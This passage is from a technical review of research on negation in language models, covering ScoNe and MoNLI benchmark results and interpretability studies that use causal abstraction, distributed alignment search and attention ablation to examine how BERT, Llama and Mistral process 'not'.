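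The paper lists 64.0% as the earlier ScoNe result for text-davinci-003, which makes the 3-billion-parameter Llama look as good as a much larger model. That figure comes from the zero-shot Hypothesis Question prompt. Tan and Blanco used nearly the same wording, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but text-davinci-003 reached 82% with its best prompt.

The table collects the main results for prompted models. Only rows with the same test pairs can be compared directly, and even those use different prompts.

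| Study | Model | Prompt or extra training | Test pairs | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | Zero-shot Hypothesis Question | All six conditions | 64 |
| She and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | Few-shot Reasoning | All six conditions | 82 |
| *DSPy7 Image* | GPT-3.5 | Zero-shot chain of thought | One scoped | 50.0 |
| *DSPy7 Image* | GPT-3.5 | Few-shot, examples by GPT-4 | One scoped | 85.5 |
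| Opsahl-Ong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Zero-shot chain of thought | All six conditions | 69.1 |
| Opsahl-Ong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Prompts chosen by MIPRO | All six conditions | 79.4 |
| Tan and Blanco | Llama-3.2-3B | Zero-shot | All six conditions | 53.4 |
| Tan and Blanco | Llama-3.2-3B | Zero-shot after affixal training | All six conditions | 64.4 |
| Tan and Blanco | Llama-3.2-3B | Zero-shot | One scoped (NMoNLI) | 48.5 |
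| Tan and Blanco | Llama-3.2-3B | Zero-shot after affixal training | One scoped (NMoNLI) | 50.0 |

Small models also have trouble with scope outside NLI. On CondaQA, the set of questions about edited Wikipedia passages, Tan and Blanco report that Llama-3.2-3B answered 58.9% of questions correctly. It answered correctly for both the original passage and its paraphrase 62.5% of the time, but for both the original and the version with a different scope only 30.1% of the time. Part of that gap is built into the test. A paraphrase keeps the answer the same and a change of scope usually doesn't, so a model that repeats its first answer will look consistent on paraphrases and usually fail when the scope changes. Still, 30.1% is almost the same as the 29.9% that text-davinci-002 scored in 2022.

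None of these retests includes a leading model of 2026. The most capable models tested, in *LangProBe*, date from 2024, and Tan, Agrawal and colleagues left out the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini because of limited time and money. The low scores of models with three billion parameters or fewer are a poor guide to how well newer and much larger models would do on ScoNe.

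## How models compute negation internally

DeBERTa's perfect score on ScoNe-NLI does not show how it reaches its answers, and Geiger and colleagues made the same point about the MoNLI scores. If two procedures give the same answer to every question, researchers can't tell from test scores which one a model uses. To find out, they have to change something inside the model and see what happens to its answers.

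Researchers have used causal abstraction to study how models compute negation. This theory defines when a simple program correctly describes the cause-and-effect structure inside a neural network. A researcher writes a program that solves the task and matches each of its variables with some part of the network's internal state. The program is a correct description if changing a variable always has the same effect on the answer as making the matching change in the network. The program may not meet this condition even if the network answers every question correctly.

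### The 2020 interventions on BERT

For MoNLI, Geiger and colleagues call the program INFER. It stores the relation between the two nouns (whether the premise noun is more specific or more general than the hypothesis noun) in a variable, then reverses the relation if the example contains "not". If BERT works like INFER, some part of BERT should store the relation, and later parts should use it.

BERT has 12 layers, and at each layer it represents every word as a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The researchers considered three positions: the premise noun, the hypothesis noun, and a special marker at the start of the input that BERT uses for classification. Three positions in 12 layers gave them 36 candidate locations.

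The first experiments used probes, which are small classifiers trained to extract a piece of information from a vector. The probes could extract the word relation at 34 of the 36 locations and the final answer at 32. But a vector can contain information that the model never uses, so probes can't show which location affects the answer.

The researchers therefore turned to interchange interventions, which replace part of a model's internal state on one input with its state on another. In their example, a negated pair changes "trees" to "elms". Elms are trees, so the label under "not" is entailment. The researchers also run BERT on a pair that changes "pugs" to "dogs" and copy the vector at the chosen location. They insert it at the same location during the trees run and let the later layers run. If the vector stores the word relation, BERT's answer should change to neutral, because the relation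 is now specific-to-general and the "not" is still in place. If the two pairs had the same word relation, the answer should stay the same.

Testing every pairing of MoNLI's 2,678 examples takes about 7 million interventions per location, too many to run at each of the 36 locations. The researchers ran a random sample at each one, picked the most promising location (the hypothesis noun at layer 3), and ran all 7 million there.

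They then looked for subsets of MoNLI in which every intervention between any two examples had the effect that INFER predicts. Finding the largest such subset is computationally infeasible, so they used a greedy search that repeatedly discarded the examples with the fewest successful interventions. The search found separate subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

If each intervention had produced a random answer, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 examples would have been below one in a hundred million. But a vector with no influence on the answer would also do better than random, because the answer should stay the same whenever two examples share a word relation. To rule this out, the researchers accepted only subsets that include interventions that change the answer.

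The title of their paper claims only that the models "partially embed" a theory of lexical entailment and negation. The four subsets together contain 245 examples, or 9% of MoNLI, and the largest involves only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns. The researchers also selected the subsets after seeing the results. The low coverage doesn't show that BERT departs from INFER on the other examples, because BERT might store the relation in different places for different sentences, or in only part of a vector, and the greedy search may have missed larger subsets.

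*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same subset method to BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, on MQNLI, another inference dataset.

### Distributed alignment search

The 2020 method treats each vector as a single unit. Splitting a vector into individual neurons (its separate numbers) doesn't necessarily help, because a network can spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both inputs are 1. The network mixes the inputs into two neurons by rotating them 20 degrees, and answers "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8.

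Inputs of 0 and 1 give neuron values of −0.34 and 0.94, so the answer is "false". Inputs of 1 and 1 give 0.60 and 1.28, so the answer is "true". Suppose a researcher wants to change only the first input from 0 to 1, and copies the first neuron's value from the second run into the first run. The sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer is still "false", although both inputs should count as 1. The intervention fails because each neuron's value depends on both inputs. If the researcher first rotates the neuron values back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are the inputs. Replacing the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the answer is correctly "true".

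Distributed alignment search uses an optimiser to learn such a rotation. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until interchanging the chosen coordinates changes the answer as the program predicts. The score is the percentage of interventions in which the network and the program give the same answer.

The researchers tried this on a version of BERT that answered all of MoNLI correctly after fine-tuning. Their program had one variable for the word relation and another for whether "not" is present. They examined only the vector of the opening marker, at three layers, to keep the rotation to a manageable size. They also tested programs with a single variable. The table shows the percentage of interventions that matched when each variable was given 256 of the 768 rotated coordinates.

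| Variables in the program | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word relation and negation | 67 | 100 | 86 |
| Word relation only | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Identity of the premise noun only | 88 | 96 | 88 |
| Word relation and negation, brute-force search without rotation | 60 | 56 | 52 |

At layer 9, BERT matched the two-variable program in 100% of interventions with a learned rotation, while a brute-force search through groups of neurons reached at most 60%. The brute-force figures may be a copying error, since the paper gives identical ones for an unrelated task, but the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one also scored much lower, at 51%. The 100% is the best of three runs, and the researchers measured it on the same data they used to learn the rotation.

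Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the "word relation" vector stored only the relation between the two nouns. Keeping the first rotation fixed, they learned a second one within the relation's coordinates and looked for a part that behaved like the premise noun alone. A vector that stored only "more specific" or "more general" would have no such part. They found a part that matched the premise noun in up to 98% of interventions, and concluded that the apparent relation is a "data structure" that holds the identities of both nouns.

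This makes the 2020 results harder to interpret. Any part of a network that holds both nouns will pass a test for the word relation, because replacing both nouns also replaces the relation between them. So the perfect match doesn't show that BERT has computed by layer 9 that dogs are animals. BERT may compute this only in the last three layers. The 2020 interventions replaced the vector of the hypothesis noun, and the researchers didn't check whether the effect of the replacement came from the relation or just from the noun. The 2023 results still support part of the original account, since information about the nouns and information about "not" occupy separate parts of the vector at layer 9, and BERT combines them later.

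Not every relation splits up in this way. The same study included a small network that takes two pairs of objects as input and computes whether the pairs either both match or both differ. The equivalent search failed to split the network's internal variable for "the first two are the same" into the two objects, scoring about 50%, no better than chance.

### The two correct programs for ScoNe

The two programs that She and colleagues wrote to solve ScoNe-NLI both start from the word relation. One uses two true/false variables to record whether the first negation has the noun in its scope and whether the second does, and reverses the relation if exactly one variable is true. The other counts the negations that have the noun in their scope and reverses the relation if the count is 1.

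The two programs always give the same answers, so they can't be distinguished by test scores, but they respond differently to interventions. For example, one pair begins "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" and has "racehorse" in the hypothesis. Both negations are scoped and cancel out, so the label is neutral. An intervention could replace one variable with its value from the sentence without negation, in which the cowboy fell off a horse.

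| Program | Variable replaced | Values before | Values after | New label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two true/false variables | First negation scoped | true, true | false, true | entailment |
| Count | Number of scoped negations | 2 | 0 | neutral |

In the first program, the second negation remains with nothing to cancel it, so the label flips. In the second, the replacement removes both negations, so the label stays the same.

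To apply this to a real model, a researcher would have to find the parts that play these roles. Matching the count program would not be enough, because a network with two true/false variables would match it too. Replacing both variables together has the same effect as replacing the count. The researcher would also have to check whether the apparent count splits into two separate variables, as the relation between words in BERT split into two nouns.

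Interventions could also show whether fine-tuned models cancel double negations or have only learned that an opening such as "There is no way that" leaves the label unchanged. A model that cancels them should represent the later "not" somewhere in its internal state. Replacing that representation with its value from a sentence without negation would leave only the outer negation active, and the label should change to entailment. The label should stay neutral in a model that relies on the opening.

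Jingyuan She and colleagues proposed this kind of analysis as future work. No published study appears to have carried it out on ScoNe, so it isn't known which program, if either, describes the models that scored perfectly.

### Can a flexible enough map match anything?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a match between a program and a network can be meaningless. Rotations are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. The researchers prove that if any invertible map is allowed, however complicated, any network can be matched to any program that solves the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, is large enough for the program, and loses no information about its input from layer to layer.

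Roughly, if every input produces a different internal state, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the state. It can then compute the program's variables itself and produce a new state that makes the network output the program's answer. The match then reflects the map's computation rather than the network's.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. In one task, for example, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to continue with "Juana". Using non-linear maps, they got a 100% match between a program for this task and language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

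The MoNLI study used only rotations, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps followed a model's real performance more closely during training. These maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task. On MoNLI, the same kind of rotation reached 100% at layer 9 but only 67% at layer 7, so it couldn't produce a match at every layer. But a rotation of 768 coordinates has nearly 295,000 adjustable values, and the MoNLI scores come from the data used to fit them. A better test would use nouns that weren't used to learn the rotation. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on new names in the mango task, the maps failed.

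Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof. They are willing to say that, in a minimal sense, every network that meets its conditions implements every such program. But they reply that this kind of implementation needn't explain anything. A good explanation should predict what a system will do with new inputs, and a contrived map that has little to do with how the system works is unlikely to help. They also note that such maps can be very hard to find. For one of the programs that Sutter and colleagues tested, even the non-linear maps stayed at about 50%.

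In this reply, Geiger and colleagues concede that a high matching score is not enough. Sutter and colleagues also think that generalisation to new inputs should be crucial, so the two groups disagree less than the proof might suggest. Neither group offers a general rule for which maps to allow. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think a network encodes information linearly, while Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

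ScoNe contains the kind of new inputs that this reply requires. The program that matched BERT on MoNLI reverses the word relation whenever "not" appears, but the ScoNe scores of DeBERTa and RoBERTa models trained on MoNLI don't fit that rule. Because these models differ from BERT, their scores are only indirect evidence against the program as an explanation of BERT.

### Working negation that later layers override

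While the BERT studies examined models that had already learned to handle "not", Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, examined models that often get it wrong. They wrote 648 prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each paired with a version without the negation, and checked which of two candidate answers each model assigned the higher probability. On the negated prompts, Mistral-7B was correct 45.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 50.5%. Without negation, both scored above 95%.

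The word "not" still affected the models' outputs, however. In 95.1% of cases for Mistral and 97.4% for Llama, adding it made the correct answer to the negated prompt more likely relative to the other candidate, though often not by enough to change the model's answer. This measure is lenient because it counts even tiny shifts.

Zhou and colleagues then disabled attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, in the later layers. From a chosen layer onward, the last word of the prompt could draw only on itself and the first token. With the best choice of layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 65.9% for Mistral and 67.8% for Llama, and performance on the other prompts barely fell. They conclude that some late attention components favour words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian", and override the correct answer. Late attention can't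 explain all of the failures, since disabling it removed only 35% to 38% of the errors.

They also traced how the models arrive at the correct answer. In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the concept it negates. Attention in the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama, then passes a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", this representation favours words such as "solid". The researchers found words related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples, and signs that the model suppressed the original concept in over 30%. They counted an example if even one of the ten most strongly affected words fitted at any of nine layers, so these figures are generous, but the same rule applied to both. They infer that models mostly build a new concept and, to a lesser extent, suppress the old one. (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues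 (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, also point to middle-layer attention, but disabling it had opposite effects on their two test sets.)

These results are relevant to She and colleagues' claim that InstructGPT can reason about negation even though it fails on ScoNe-NLI. They based that claim on a different test, ScoNe-NLG. Zhou and colleagues have more direct evidence of a hidden ability, because their model answered the same prompts correctly when they disabled part of it.

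However, they studied different models and an easier kind of negation. Naming an animal that isn't an amphibian doesn't require working out which of several words a "not" applies to, or reversing an entailment between two nouns. Their results make it more plausible that a model can have an ability its answers don't show, but they don't establish that InstructGPT had the ability ScoNe-NLI tests. She et al. couldn't run this kind of experiment on InstructGPT because they had access to it only through OpenAI's API. Researchers could run one on an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B by disabling late attention and checking whether accuracy rises on the ScoNe-NLI conditions with exactly one scoped negation.
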